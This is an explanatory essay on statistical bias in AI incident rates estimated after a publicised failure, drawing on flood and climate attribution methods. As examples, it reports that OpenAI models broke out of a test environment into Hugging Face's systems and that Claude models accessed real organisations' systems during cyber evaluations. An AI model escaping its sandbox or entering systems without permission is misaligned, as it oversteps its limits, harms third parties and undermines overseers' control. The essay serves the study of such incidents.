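# Estimating how often severe AI incidents happen when a publicised failure prompts the estimate

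## Why the timing of an analysis matters

An AI incident rate estimates how often AI systems cause some kind of harm for a given amount of use. People mostly want one just after a harm has made the news, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to self-harm or a car on automatic steering killing its driver. Someone then goes through the records, counts the similar cases up to that day and divides by the time or use that produced them. That count is bound to include the event that prompted it, and without that event nobody would have been counting at that time.

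On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, failed to brake for a tractor-trailer turning left in front of it in Williston, Florida, and the car's driver died. On June 30, as Scientific American's *What the First Driverless Car Fatality Means for Self-Driving Tech* reported, Tesla noted that this was the first known death in just over 130 million miles of Autopilot driving. The company compared this with a US average of one death every 94 million miles. CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles (Updates)* (2016) reprinted the statement, along with an observer's objection that this was "not enough data to allow a meaningful statement." The objection is right, but the timing of the figure is also a problem. Tesla had no occasion to announce a first death until somebody died, so the announced number of deaths could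 never have been zero, even though the count was zero until the crash.

Agencies often commission new estimates of flood risk straight after a big flood. In effect, they follow an unwritten *stopping rule*, which decides when data collection ends and analysis begins. *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules* (Barlow, Sherlock and Tawn, 2019) examines this habit. The timing can bias the estimates substantially and make the confidence intervals unreliable. *Timing and spatial selection bias in rapid extreme event attribution* (Miralles and Davison, 2023) applies the idea to climate science, where researchers rush to assess a disaster just after it strikes. The event that prompts such a study is called the *trigger event*. Nobody seems to have applied corrections for this bias to AI incident data yet, so extending the flood results to AI is an inference that needs its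 own checks.

### Rates, exposure and the Poisson process

A *rate* is the expected number of incidents per unit of *exposure*, the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred. For example, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, counted 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles of driverless operation by Waymo's robotaxis (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*). That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, which Smart Cities Dive compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Because the count includes 64 crashes, dropping the last one would change the rate by less than 2%.

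Exposure is much harder to determine for general-purpose models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which its Claude models might have had internet access. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases the scan found of a model getting into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from transcripts the first scan had missed, and reports that a later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as bad.

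Three in 141,000 is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The wide search behind the second rate included a huge number of transcripts with no sign of internet access, and a first pass flagged only 9.2 million for a closer look. A model without internet access can't break into anyone's server, so most of the 481 million transcripts offered little opportunity for this kind of incident.

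The numerator needs the same care. A *severe incident* is an event in which an AI system causes harm above a stated level, and a rate is hard to interpret without that level. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents of troubling model behaviour, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the Hugging Face break-in as the most severe incident the company had seen. The count for the same few months could therefore be tens of thousands or a handful, depending on the level of harm the analyst chooses. Mills also noted that the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a small percentage can be a very large number. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, repeated the large number as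 a "toll" without giving a denominator.

The usual starting model for incident counts is the *Poisson process*, in which events occur independently at a constant rate. If the true rate is three incidents a year, there is a 5% chance of a year with none and an 8% chance of a year with six or more, so one year with many incidents is weak evidence that the rate has risen. AI incidents don't fit either assumption well. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left the internet connected, so they were hardly independent. The rate also presumably changes as companies replace their models and people find new uses for them.

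To get from a count to a rate, analysts use *likelihood*: the probability of the data they actually saw, calculated for each value the unknown rate might have. For a rate $\lambda$ and an exposure $E$, the Poisson process gives the probability of exactly $k$ incidents as

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda E}(\lambda E)^k}{k!}$$

Tesla's Autopilot figure was one death in 130 million miles. If that was the true rate, the probability of seeing exactly one death over that distance was 37%. If the true rate was the national one, one death per 94 million miles, the probability was 35%. The lower rate fits slightly better, but the difference is far too small to support a claim that Autopilot was safer.

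### Severity and the tail

People who ask for "the risk" often want to know both how often severe incidents happen and how large the rare ones get, but don't say so. *Severity* is the size of the harm in one incident, on a stated scale such as deaths, dollars or records exposed. In one episode that Mills listed, OpenAI agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, so its severity is 53 on a scale of leaked images. The *tail* of a distribution is the part that covers its rarest and largest values, which here would include a leak of fifty million images.

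Flood engineers define a *return period* as the average time between events of at least a given size, and a *return level* as the size exceeded on average once in a given period. The 200-year flood is a return level, and 200 years is its return period. The name "200-year flood" misleads people, because a flood at least that big has a 1-in-200 chance of happening in any year, including the year after the last one. Someone who lives by the river for 30 years has about a 14% chance of seeing one.

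If incidents happen at rate $\lambda$ and a share $p$ of them exceed some size, incidents above that size happen at rate $\lambda p$ and have a return period of $1/(\lambda p)$. A trigger event affects the estimates of $\lambda$ and $p$ very differently. Suppose an insurer has ten years of records containing 100 AI failures, none costing more than $100 million. Then a failure costs $300 million, and the insurer orders an analysis. The estimated overall rate rises only from 10 a year to 10.1, but losses above $100 million, which had never appeared in the records, are now estimated to happen once in ten years.

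In Tesla's case, the event that triggered the analysis dominated the estimated rate because it was the only event. As a rough guide, the trigger badly distorts a rate when there are few events. It can distort an estimate of the tail even when the record is long, because the largest values carry most of the information about the tail. Barlow and colleagues had 47 years of earlier data for their main example, the river Lune in northern England, and one flood still changed their tail estimate.

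### Bias and coverage

Nobody can tell from a single estimate whether its timing has distorted it, so statisticians ask how the method would behave if the whole exercise were repeated many times. One of their two main measures is *bias*, the difference between the average of those repeated estimates and the true value. For example, someone could roll a fair die until the first six, then estimate the chance of a six as one divided by the number of rolls. The true chance is 17%, but the estimates average about 36%, largely because one run in six ends on the first roll and gives an estimate of 100%. Deciding beforehand to roll sixty times, and using the share of rolls that are sixes as the estimate, removes the bias.

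*Coverage* is the share of repeated samples in which a confidence interval contains the true value. If a method is supposed to give 95% intervals, but the interval contains the true value in only 80 samples out of 100, its coverage is 80%, and anyone who relies on the 95% figure will be too confident.

Using the likelihood does not automatically correct for the stopping rule. Barlow and colleagues set out a well-known result that, as long as the rule depends only on the data, the likelihood has the same shape whether the analyst planned the length of the record or stopped at a large event. For example, the ratio of likelihoods for Tesla's two candidate rates is the same whether the plan was to drive 130 million miles and count deaths or to drive until someone died. The best-fitting rate is also the same. But the two plans differ in which other records could have occurred, and bias and coverage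 both depend on those records.

Some statisticians argue that an estimate prompted by a failure needs no correction for its timing. Under the likelihood principle, the data inform the estimate only through the likelihood, so records that could have occurred but did not are irrelevant. This is a reasonable position on what a single dataset shows, but it is less satisfactory for an agency that will order a new analysis after every disaster, because the average error of those analyses will affect the agency over the years.

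Leaving out the trigger event doesn't solve the problem. Miralles and Davison explain intuitively that an ordinary fit makes the event look less exceptional than it was if the event is included, and more exceptional if it is left out. Barlow and colleagues also consider it perverse to tell a flood agency to ignore the kind of event it has to design for.

### Three sources of error

The stopping rule is one source of error, and the flood work addresses it most directly. Because an event prompts the analysis, the record is certain to end with an event.

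A publicised incident also influences which harm an analyst chooses to study. An analyst who reads about a suicide involving a chatbot counts similar suicides and leaves out the dozens of other harms that might have made the news first. Suppose a safety office watches fifty kinds of AI harm, each with an independent 2% chance of a severe incident in a given year. The chance that at least one of the fifty produces an incident that year is 64%. Any kind that does will seem to have been underestimated, even if the 2% was right. Miralles and Davison study the geographical version of this problem, where researchers choose a place to analyse because an extreme event struck there.

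Publicity also affects which incidents people record. An AI incident database is a public catalogue of harms and near misses involving AI systems. Its editors compile it largely from news reports and voluntary submissions. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, warn that a rise in recorded incidents could reflect more harm per use, more use, or a burst of media attention, and the raw count can't show which. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which presents a catalogue of failures by AI agents, states that none of its counts estimates incidence or prevalence.

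A publicised failure also sends people looking through old records. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first batch did not know that anyone had accessed their systems until the company told them. Those incidents would probably have gone unrecorded if OpenAI's failure hadn't prompted the search. The search was worth doing, but it raised the count without any change in how often models break into systems. A count raised by publicity can still be too low. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for an AI insurance market, compares the effects of publicity and underreporting on one news-based database and concludes that underreporting has much the larger effect.

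### Who uses the figures

Floods are the clearest example of the harm a wrong estimate can do. The UK spends £400–500 million a year on flood defences, and 2 million properties are exposed. Overestimating the risk leads to spending on unnecessary defences, while underestimating it leaves people with defences that are too weak.

AI laboratories face a similar problem when they decide whether to stop work. Anthropic suspended every cyber evaluation that might reach the public internet, Xinhua reported, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. If the estimated rate is too high, a laboratory cancels tests that would have exposed real dangers, and if it is too low, the tests resume with the same security gap. Some at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face incident as a one-off, according to Mills, while other executives and safety researchers doubt that the companies can prevent every repeat.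 The estimates are also used in public documents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) mentions risk reports every three to six months, with standalone reports in between.

Regulators have to decide which harms deserve attention first. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, interviewed safety practitioners, including staff at government institutes, and found a consistent need to know which harms are becoming more frequent or more severe. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data after release, but doesn't specify how to analyse it. A regulator that overestimates how often a recently publicised harm happens diverts inspectors from less publicised harms, and one that underestimates a growing problem leaves it unaddressed.

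An insurer that overestimates how often severe AI incidents happen sets its premiums too high, which drives customers away or leaves them without cover. If it underestimates the frequency, it doesn't collect enough in premiums to pay the claims.

Courts may also use these estimates. Families have brought wrongful-death suits alleging that chatbots lacked adequate safeguards, and The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* noted that the break-ins raise questions of liability. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, argues that the agent failures were foreseeable and that this may come up in lawsuits. A rate that includes the harm in dispute makes that harm look more foreseeable than it was, which is unfair to the defendant. But a judge who uses a rate that excludes the harm to measure the present danger may let an unsafe product stay on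 sale. Negligence generally depends on what the defendant could have foreseen at the time, so the right record for that question ends the day before the incident, even though it leaves out the most relevant evidence about the next one.

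## Identifying what set off the analysis

Analysts can't allow for a stopping rule until they have some idea what it was. The people who order an analysis rarely write the rule down, so analysts have to infer it from the request for new figures. After a flood, for example, they can ask whether the request would still have come if the river had risen a little less, and whether any earlier flood would have led to the same request.

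### Fixed and variable thresholds

Barlow and colleagues study two simple rules and expect real decisions to fall somewhere between them. Under a *fixed-threshold rule*, the record ends the first time an observation exceeds a set level $c$. If $X_n$ is the highest flow in year $n$, the number of years in the record is

$$N = \min\{n : X_n > c\}$$

The level might be the height of a flood wall, or the flow at which water gets into houses. New data don't change it.

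Under a *variable-threshold rule*, the record ends when an observation exceeds what the earlier data suggested was a very rare size. The agency picks a return period of $k$ years, say 200, and re-estimates the 200-year flood every year from the data so far. If $\hat{x}_k$ is that estimate, then

$$N = \min\{n : X_n > \hat{x}_k(X_1,\dots,X_{n-1})\}$$

A flood that would have set off an analysis in year 15 might not do so in year 40, because larger floods in between have raised the estimate. The two rules bias the results by different amounts, so it matters which one better matches what happens in practice.

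Under a fixed rule, $c$ must be at least as high as every earlier observation and lower than the last one. On the Lune, the highest earlier flow was about 1,400 cubic metres per second, in 1995, and the flood of December 2015 reached 1,740, so $c$ lies between them. Barlow and colleagues used the midpoint, 1,568, as an illustration, but noted an argument for a lower value, since the 1995 flow had already caused flooding. They also could not say how rare the chosen level was, because its estimated return period was 90 years with the 2015 flood in the data and 550 years without it.

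The same check showed that the variable rule, in its simple form, can't have produced a record that runs to 2015. The 1995 flood was bigger than the maximum implied by the earlier data, so an agency following the rule would have stopped in 1995 whatever $k$ it had picked. Barlow and colleagues instead assumed that the 2015 flood was the second to pass the threshold, and tried values of $k$ from 200 to 2,500.

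Real decisions mix the two rules because past estimates and events influence the thresholds. A flood wall has a fixed height, but engineers chose that height using an earlier estimate of the return level, and they may raise the wall after a bad flood. Barlow and colleagues also mention triggers that fit neither rule, such as a run of fairly large floods with no single extreme one, or high water in many places at once.

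Both rules have AI counterparts, though applying them to AI is an inference from the flood work. A carmaker that reviews its record after any death follows a fixed rule, and so does a company that investigates only when an incident is serious enough for the law to require a report. When Altman called the Hugging Face break-in the most severe incident OpenAI had seen, he was comparing it with the company's earlier incidents, which is closer to a variable rule. AI analyses probably follow a variable rule more often, because people get used to failures. One death on Autopilot was international news in 2016, and a similar crash now would probably attract less attention. An analyst who assumes the same threshold applied throughout the record could easily be wrong.

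### Reconstructing a rule from documents

Some climate scientists have written down much of their rule for choosing which disasters to study. World Weather Attribution is an international group that investigates whether climate change made a particular disaster more likely or more intense, usually within weeks. It has done more than 100 rapid studies, according to its *Methods*. *Pathways and pitfalls in extreme event attribution* (van Oldenborgh, van der Wiel and colleagues, 2021) gives the group's criteria: at least 100 deaths, or at least a million people or half of the population affected. The group uses more indirect measures for heatwaves and cold spells because nobody knows their true toll in time.

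Meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee a study. A member of the group explained in Mongabay's *How science links extreme weather disasters* (2025) that the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre monitors disaster alerts and sends the team what it calls a "trigger". The team meets once a week to choose among these triggers. According to World Weather Attribution's *FAQs*, the choice also depends on whether the researchers have time, whether local scientists can help, whether there is enough data, and whether the group has already done a study in that country. Two floods with the same death toll may therefore be treated differently, and an analyst who took "100 deaths" as the whole rule would misjudge some cases.

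*A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2020), the group's method paper, separates triggers based on impact from those based on demand, such as a request from a national weather service or a debate in the media. In practice scientists use both. Under the protocol, teams should also record clearly why they did or did not analyse each event. The rejected events are very useful for reconstructing a team's rule for choosing what to study. If a team with enough time and data turned down a flood that killed 80 people and studied one that killed 120, its threshold was probably between the two. An AI laboratory could keep a similar list of the incidents it decided not to investigate.

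Even a written criterion may use a different variable from the one the analyst models. World Weather Attribution uses deaths to choose events, but its studies analyse rainfall or temperature, and the amount of rain that kills 100 people varies from place to place. The analyst still has to translate the criterion into a threshold on the variable in the data. AI analyses have the same problem whenever press coverage prompts the work and the analyst measures severity in dollars.

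Miralles and Davison, in *Timing and spatial selection bias in rapid extreme event attribution*, reconstruct rules from remarks in published studies about what counts as extreme. A study of the August 2016 floods in Louisiana noted that three-day rainfall in places had exceeded three times the average annual three-day maximum. They turned this into a rule for the study's 19 weather stations, which was to calculate each station's average for 1950–2000, then stop in the first year from 2001 onwards in which any station recorded at least three times its own average.

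For the 2016 heatwave around Phalodi in India, the original study had treated a heatwave as extreme if the highest temperature was at least 4 or 5 degrees above its 1981–2010 average. If $\text{TXx}_t$ is the highest temperature in year $t$, the reconstructed rule is

$$T = \min\{t \geq 2010 : \text{TXx}_t - \overline{\text{TXx}}_{1981\text{–}2010} \geq 4\}$$

They found no clear rule for the 1999 floods in Vargas, Venezuela, so for illustration they used the first rainfall above the 100-year level estimated from the first two decades of data. In all three cases the threshold depends only on the early data, which is a practical compromise between a fixed rule and a variable one.

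The weakness of this method is that people wrote the remarks after the disaster. Miralles and Davison accept the Louisiana rule only if the rainfall of August 2016 did not influence the "three times" definition. It may well have, because someone describing a disaster tends to look for a round number that it exceeded. If the rain had reached only 2.6 times the average, the study might have mentioned two and a half times instead.

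Completely watertight inferences look unattainable, so the analyst should write down several plausible rules for what would have triggered the analysis and repeat it under each. If the estimate barely changes, the exact rule matters little. If it changes a lot, the analyst should report the whole range.

Anthropic's search of its test transcripts in July 2026 shows how this might work for AI. OpenAI's disclosure of a break-in prompted the search. Anthropic might have searched after a break-in by any company's model, only after one that made the news, or only after one that raised doubts about its own tests. Under each of these rules, Anthropic's count ended when it did because of another company's failure. Since that failure wasn't in Anthropic's own data, the count could have been zero, which was impossible for Tesla's count of Autopilot deaths.

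That makes the timing problem milder but may not remove it. Miralles and Davison simulated pairs of related series in which only one was subject to the stopping rule, and the timing distorted the estimates for the other too. Failures at different laboratories may be related in this way, since their models and tests are similar.

### Selection among several series

The analyst also has to ask where else an event could have led to the same analysis. Imagine that someone monitors $S$ separate series, such as rainfall in $S$ towns or losses from $S$ kinds of AI failure, and studies whichever one produces a shock. Within its own series, the event has a return period of $m$ years. The chance that this series gets through a year without an event that rare is $1 - 1/m$. If the series are independent, the chance that all of them do is $(1 - 1/m)^S$. Let $m_S$ be the return period of an equally rare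 event in any of the series. The chance of a year without one is then $1 - 1/m_S$, so

$$1 - \frac{1}{m_S} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^S \quad\text{and}\quad m_S = \frac{1}{1 - (1 - 1/m)^S}$$

When $m$ is much larger than $S$, this is roughly $m/S$.

For example, a regulator might track 24 independent categories of AI harm, one of which has just produced a once-in-50-years event. The formula gives $1/(1 - 0.98^{24})$, so an event this rare occurs somewhere about every 2.6 years. (The shortcut gives 2.1 years, which is too low because 50 isn't much larger than 24.)

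Both figures are correct, but they apply to different users. An insurer that covered only this category, and chose it before the event, should use the 50-year figure. A regulator who would have reacted to an event in any of the 24 categories should expect one every few years, even if AI is getting no more dangerous.

Real series are seldom independent. Hot weather in one town usually means hot weather in the next, and a flaw in a widely used AI model could cause several kinds of harm in the same week. To allow for this, Miralles and Davison replace $S$ with a number $\chi$, the *extremal coefficient*, which measures how many independent series the dependent ones are equivalent to:

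$$m_\chi = \frac{1}{1 - (1 - 1/m)^\chi}$$

$\chi$ is 1 if the extremes always occur together and $S$ if they are independent. If the regulator's 24 categories behaved like eight independent ones, a 50-year event would occur in at least one category about every 6.7 years.

Miralles and Davison applied the formula to the Phalodi heatwave. Their dataset had no series for Phalodi, so they used two nearby stations, Jodhpur and Bikaner. An ordinary fit gave the 2016 temperature at Jodhpur a return period of 51 years. They assumed that an equally extreme temperature at Bikaner would have led to the same analysis, which makes $S$ equal to 2. From the relationship between the two stations' annual maxima they estimated $\chi$ as 1.43, which lowered the return period to around 36 years. If the stations had been independent, it would have fallen to about 26 years.

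With only two stations, the correction is smaller than the ordinary uncertainty, as the 95% confidence interval for the 51 years ran from 26 to 91. With dozens of AI harms, it could easily be larger. Estimating $\chi$ for those harms would take a long record of extremes in every category, and AI systems haven't been around long enough to provide one. A reasonable alternative is to report the return period at both ends of the range, with $\chi$ equal to 1 and to $S$. A pattern in small incidents may not hold for large ones. Miralles and Davison note that rainfall at separate sites often gets closer to independence as the events get rarer, and AI harms might do the same.

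### Defining the class around the event

The formula assumes that the series was defined before the event, but the analyst often defines the class of incidents afterwards, using details of the event itself. Epidemiologists know this problem from reports of cancer clusters, where an investigator who draws the study area tightly around the patients' homes will find a high rate in almost any town.

Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017, is a well-documented case from climate science. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues report that three-day rainfall as heavy as Houston's had a return period of more than 9,000 years at a single station, but roughly 800 years anywhere on the US Gulf Coast. The same rain looked at least eleven times rarer when the analysis considered only the place where it fell.

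Averaging over the affected area has a similar effect. If a team averages rainfall over exactly the area that flooded, the event automatically looks very rare, because another storm of the same size will usually fall a little to one side and only partly count. World Weather Attribution does, however, use the event to draw boundaries. Its study of the April 2023 heatwave covered the parts of Spain, Portugal, Morocco and Algeria where the heat was most extreme, although the heatwave affected a much larger area. Christiansen (2015), in *The Role of the Selection Problem and Non-Gaussianity*, examined whether to look for similar events only in the immediate neighbourhood or over a wider area, and found that the choice seriously affects the results.

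A narrow class can also make an AI incident look too frequent. Suppose ten chatbots each have 100 million conversations in a year, and in one conversation a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm. The rate across all ten is one incident per billion conversations. An analyst who considers only the chatbot in the news gets one per 100 million. If teenagers account for 5% of that chatbot's conversations and the analyst counts only those, the rate becomes one per 5 million. The rate rises 200-fold because each step removes conversations but keeps the incident.

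The same narrowing can make the incident look unprecedented. Chatbots may have encouraged self-harm in dozens of earlier cases, but if none involved this product and this age group, a newspaper can call the incident the first of its kind. Readers could then see the same harm described as both alarmingly common and unprecedented.

Narrowing the class is sometimes right. Teenagers may be at greater risk than adults, and a safety team would want to know by how much. But the reason for singling them out has to be independent of the incident. When van Oldenborgh and colleagues studied the 2015 drought in Ethiopia, they moved the northern edge of the study area from 14°N to 13°N because local experts told them that the Red Sea influences conditions farther north, which would have been a good reason even without the drought.

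Their general approach is to define a class as all events at least as severe as the observed one on a single scale. The observed event then sets only the threshold, and researchers could use the same procedure for a past or fictitious event. An analyst of AI incidents can similarly ask whether the class would have been the same if the victim had been 30 years old, or if a competitor had made the chatbot.

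### The dispute over selection in climate studies

Critics such as Patrick Brown say that attribution scientists are selective about which disasters they study. His January 2025 essay for the Breakthrough Institute, *Do Climate Attribution Studies Tell the Full Story?*, cites a catalogue of more than 600 studies, in which climate change had made about 75% of the events more intense or more likely and only 9% less so. The catalogue contains 205 studies of extreme heat but only 57 of extreme winter weather. Brown attributes this to researchers picking events they already expect climate change to have made worse. He adds that journals prefer significant results and the media prefer alarming ones.

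His most interesting argument is that, whatever anyone's motives, studies prompted by droughts mostly cover places where droughts are getting worse, because droughts occur more often there. He took a climate model's simulation of the 21st century and marked the places where a once-in-50-years drought occurred, since such droughts would lead to a study. Warming reduced the intensity of these droughts by about 1% over all locations, but increased it by 18% in the marked places. The 18% comes from one model and one kind of disaster, so it isn't a general figure, but the mechanism should apply to any hazard whose trend differs from place to place.

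World Weather Attribution's scientists reject the charge that they pick events to get the answer they expect. They explain on PreventionWeb that they explicitly leave the expected influence of climate change out of their criteria for choosing which events to study, and that they consider a finding of no influence just as useful. Some of their studies have found no influence.

In 2021 van Oldenborgh and colleagues acknowledged that even perfectly objective criteria for choosing which events to study would leave out events that are becoming rarer. For example, England last had spring snowmelt floods some decades ago, so no attribution study has shown that they have become less common. They also acknowledged that people ask about climate change most often when they already suspect it. They concluded that although each study can aim to be unbiased, a set of studies does not give an unbiased estimate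 of climate change's effect on extreme events in general.

The remaining disagreement is mostly over how much selection affects individual studies. Brown's evidence is weaker on this point because he relies largely on the researchers' stated aims and funding. The National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026) recommends periodic peer review of programmes that produce rapid studies, partly to identify types of event they have neglected.

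AI analyses could develop the same gap. When companies largely fix a problem, it stops producing publicised failures, and nobody orders a study that would show the decline. Averaging ten years of failure-prompted estimates would therefore overstate how often severe incidents happen, even if every estimate was sound.

### Questions to answer in writing

An analyst should answer four questions in writing, preferably before calculating anything, because it is easy to justify a rule after seeing the estimate it produces. Tesla's 2016 figure of one death in 130 million miles illustrates possible answers.

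- What would have prompted this analysis? For Tesla, the answer is presumably any death with Autopilot switched on. If it also took a regulator's inquiry or a newspaper story, the rule is narrower, and the analyst should try both versions.
- In which systems? Tesla would hardly have published its figure after a death in another company's car, so there was only one series. A journalist writing about driver assistance would have covered a death in any make of car, and for the journalist $S$ is the number of makes.
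- Since when? The rule starts on the date from which an event would have led to an analysis, which may be later than the start of the data. Barlow and colleagues start theirs after the first ten years of the Lune record, because nobody would estimate a very rare flood from less. Many chatbot harms probably happened before anyone was looking for them, and an analyst shouldn't treat those years as years in which a severe incident would have stopped the count.
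- At what size? The answer should be the smallest event that would have been enough, on the same scale as the data, with a lowest and a highest plausible value. One death is a clear threshold, but if a serious injury would also have led Tesla to publish, the count should include serious injuries. For the Hugging Face break-in, the lowest plausible value is the worst earlier incident that OpenAI let pass without a review, and the highest is the break-in itself.

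## Estimating a rate when the count ends on a failure

Once an analyst has a plausible stopping rule, correcting a simple rate takes little arithmetic, as dice can show. In the earlier example, stopping at the first six gave an average estimate of 36% when the true chance was 17%. Stopping at the second six lowers the average to about 26%, which is still too high.

Barlow and colleagues give the general result. Suppose each trial succeeds with probability $\theta$. If the analyst fixes the number of trials $n$ in advance, the number of successes $R$ varies, and the proportion $R/n$ averages exactly $\theta$. If the analyst instead stops at the $r$-th success, the number of trials $N$ varies, and

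$$E\left[\frac{r}{N}\right] = r\,E\left[\frac{1}{N}\right] \geq \frac{r}{E[N]} = \theta$$

The inequality holds because short runs raise $1/N$ by more than long runs lower it. For example, runs of 2 and 10 rolls average 6 rolls, but 1/2 and 1/10 average 0.3, well above 1/6.

Statisticians call the second design *inverse sampling*. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1945 that $(r-1)/(N-1)$ is an unbiased estimate when $r$ is at least 2. The last trial was certain to be a success, so he subtracts it from both counts. If the second six comes on the ninth roll, the ordinary estimate is 2/9, or 22%, and Haldane's is 1/8, or 12.5%.

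### Waiting for a set number of incidents

Miles and conversations add up almost continuously, so the Poisson process suits them better than separate trials. Let $T$ be the exposure when the $r$-th incident happens. The *standard estimate* of the rate, which includes the trigger event and treats the length of the record as fixed in advance, is $r/T$. If incidents occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, then $T$ has a gamma distribution, and the standard estimate averages

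$$E\left[\frac{r}{T}\right] = \int_0^\infty \frac{r}{t}\cdot\frac{\lambda^r t^{r-1}e^{-\lambda t}}{(r-1)!}\,dt = \frac{r}{r-1}\,\lambda \qquad (r \geq 2)$$

The estimated rate is, on average, twice the true rate when the count stops at the second incident, 1.25 times at the fifth and 1.05 times at the twentieth. Stopping the count at an incident therefore greatly inflates estimates for very rare harms, but the effect soon becomes negligible for common ones.

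The formula also shows that using $(r-1)/T$ removes the bias. This *exclusion estimate* leaves the trigger event out of the count but keeps all the exposure. Barlow and colleagues note that many corrections of this sort, including some for clinical trials that stop early, reduce the bias but make individual estimates more variable. The correction for a Poisson rate does not have this trade-off. With five incidents, it reduces the root-mean-square error from 76% of the true rate to 58%.

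With one incident, the standard estimate $1/T$ has no finite average, because a few systems fail almost immediately. About one first failure in ten comes so early that the estimate is more than ten times the true rate, and about one in a hundred makes it more than a hundred times the true rate. Each further factor of ten adds roughly the same amount to the average, so the sum grows without limit.

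The exclusion estimate is no use here either. $(1-1)/T$ is zero whether the first failure came after ten miles or ten billion, so the zero is not evidence of safety. The correction fails because no formula that uses only $T$ can be unbiased for the rate when $r$ is 1. An analyst should report an interval instead.

$T$ is an unbiased estimate of the average exposure per incident, $1/\lambda$. "One death per 130 million miles" is therefore an unbiased estimate of miles per death, but the same figure written as 0.77 deaths per 100 million miles has infinite bias as an estimate of the death rate. This dependence on scale is one reason not to judge a method by bias alone.

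The same reasoning applies to a count that stops at the first incident above some level of harm. Belzile and Davison (2021), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, apply it to the rainfall that devastated Vargas, Venezuela, in 1999. They assume that data collection would have ended on the first day with more than 282 millimetres of rain, the largest two-day total previously reported. If rainfall events form a Poisson process, the wait for such a day is exponentially distributed and independent of the smaller events before it.

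If a death prompts a count of both deaths and minor injuries, the timing distorts the death rate but not the rate of minor injuries in other crashes, because those injuries are independent of the death. An AI company that starts counting after a severe incident could still fairly estimate the rate of its less severe ones, provided they are independent of the severe ones and the publicity hasn't changed how many of them people report.

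### Looking back over a fixed window

Many analysts don't count from the beginning. They take the past year, or the past ten million conversations, up to the latest failure. Let $w$ be the length of this window. In a Poisson process, incidents in separate stretches of exposure are independent, so an incident at the end doesn't affect how many there were earlier. The rest of the window holds $\lambda w$ incidents on average, and the trigger adds one:

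$$E[\text{count}] = 1 + \lambda w, \qquad E\left[\frac{\text{count}}{w}\right] = \lambda + \frac{1}{w}$$

If a company has two severe incidents a year and looks back over a year whenever one happens, it will count three on average and overestimate the rate by half. If it has one every ten years, the same method will give an average estimate eleven times the true rate. Leaving out the incident that prompted the estimate, while still dividing by the full length of the window, removes the bias. The count will then sometimes be zero, but this is less of a problem than in a count that stops at the first incident, because other windows will contain two or three earlier incidents and the average will be correct.

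Leaving the triggering incident out of the count is consistent with the warning that omitting a large flood makes it look rarer than it was, because that warning concerns severity. In a rate, each incident counts once, and the trigger is the only one that was certain to be in the record. Its size was not certain, so it should stay in the estimate of severity, where it is some of the best evidence about the tail.

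The window result relies on incidents being independent. The four break-ins by Anthropic's models happened in tests with the same misconfiguration, and a window that ends on one incident in such a cluster will tend to contain others. The estimated rate will then still be too high if the analyst drops only the incident that prompted the estimate. Counting each cluster as one incident would help, though nobody seems to have tested this on AI data. The analyst also has to decide what counts as a cluster before seeing how that choice affects the estimate.

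### Intervals for time-ended and failure-ended records

Reliability engineers run components until they break, so they have long had separate formulas for tests that end at a set time and tests that end at a set number of failures. If a test ends on the $r$-th failure, $2\lambda T$ follows a chi-square distribution with $2r$ degrees of freedom. Let $\chi^2_{p,d}$ be the value that a chi-square variable with $d$ degrees of freedom falls below with probability $p$. The 95% intervals for the rate are

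$$\text{failure-ended: } \left(\frac{\chi^2_{0.025,\,2r}}{2T},\ \frac{\chi^2_{0.975,\,2r}}{2T}\right) \qquad \text{time-ended: } \left(\frac{\chi^2_{0.025,\,2r}}{2T},\ \frac{\chi^2_{0.975,\,2r+2}}{2T}\right)$$

The lower limits are the same. The time-ended upper limit is higher because the next failure might have been about to happen when the test ended. Dividing the numbers below by $T$ gives the limits for a rate.

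| Incidents ($r$) | Average of $r/T$, as a multiple of the true rate | Lower limit, both | Upper limit, failure-ended | Upper limit, time-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no finite average | 0.025 | 3.69 | 5.57 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.24 | 5.57 | 7.22 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.62 | 10.24 | 11.67 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 12.22 | 29.67 | 30.89 |

Using the time-ended formula on a failure-ended record is a fairly harmless mistake. With one incident, the interval contains the true rate if $\lambda T$ lies between 0.025 and 5.57, which has probability $e^{-0.025} - e^{-5.57}$, or about 97%. The coverage is slightly above the nominal 95%, but the upper limit is about 50% higher than necessary.

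For a fixed window, the analyst can leave out the trigger and apply the time-ended formula to the other incidents. If there were no others, the corrected estimate is zero, with a lower limit of zero and an upper limit of $3.69/w$. The interval therefore still includes rates nearly four times the uncorrected estimate of $1/w$.

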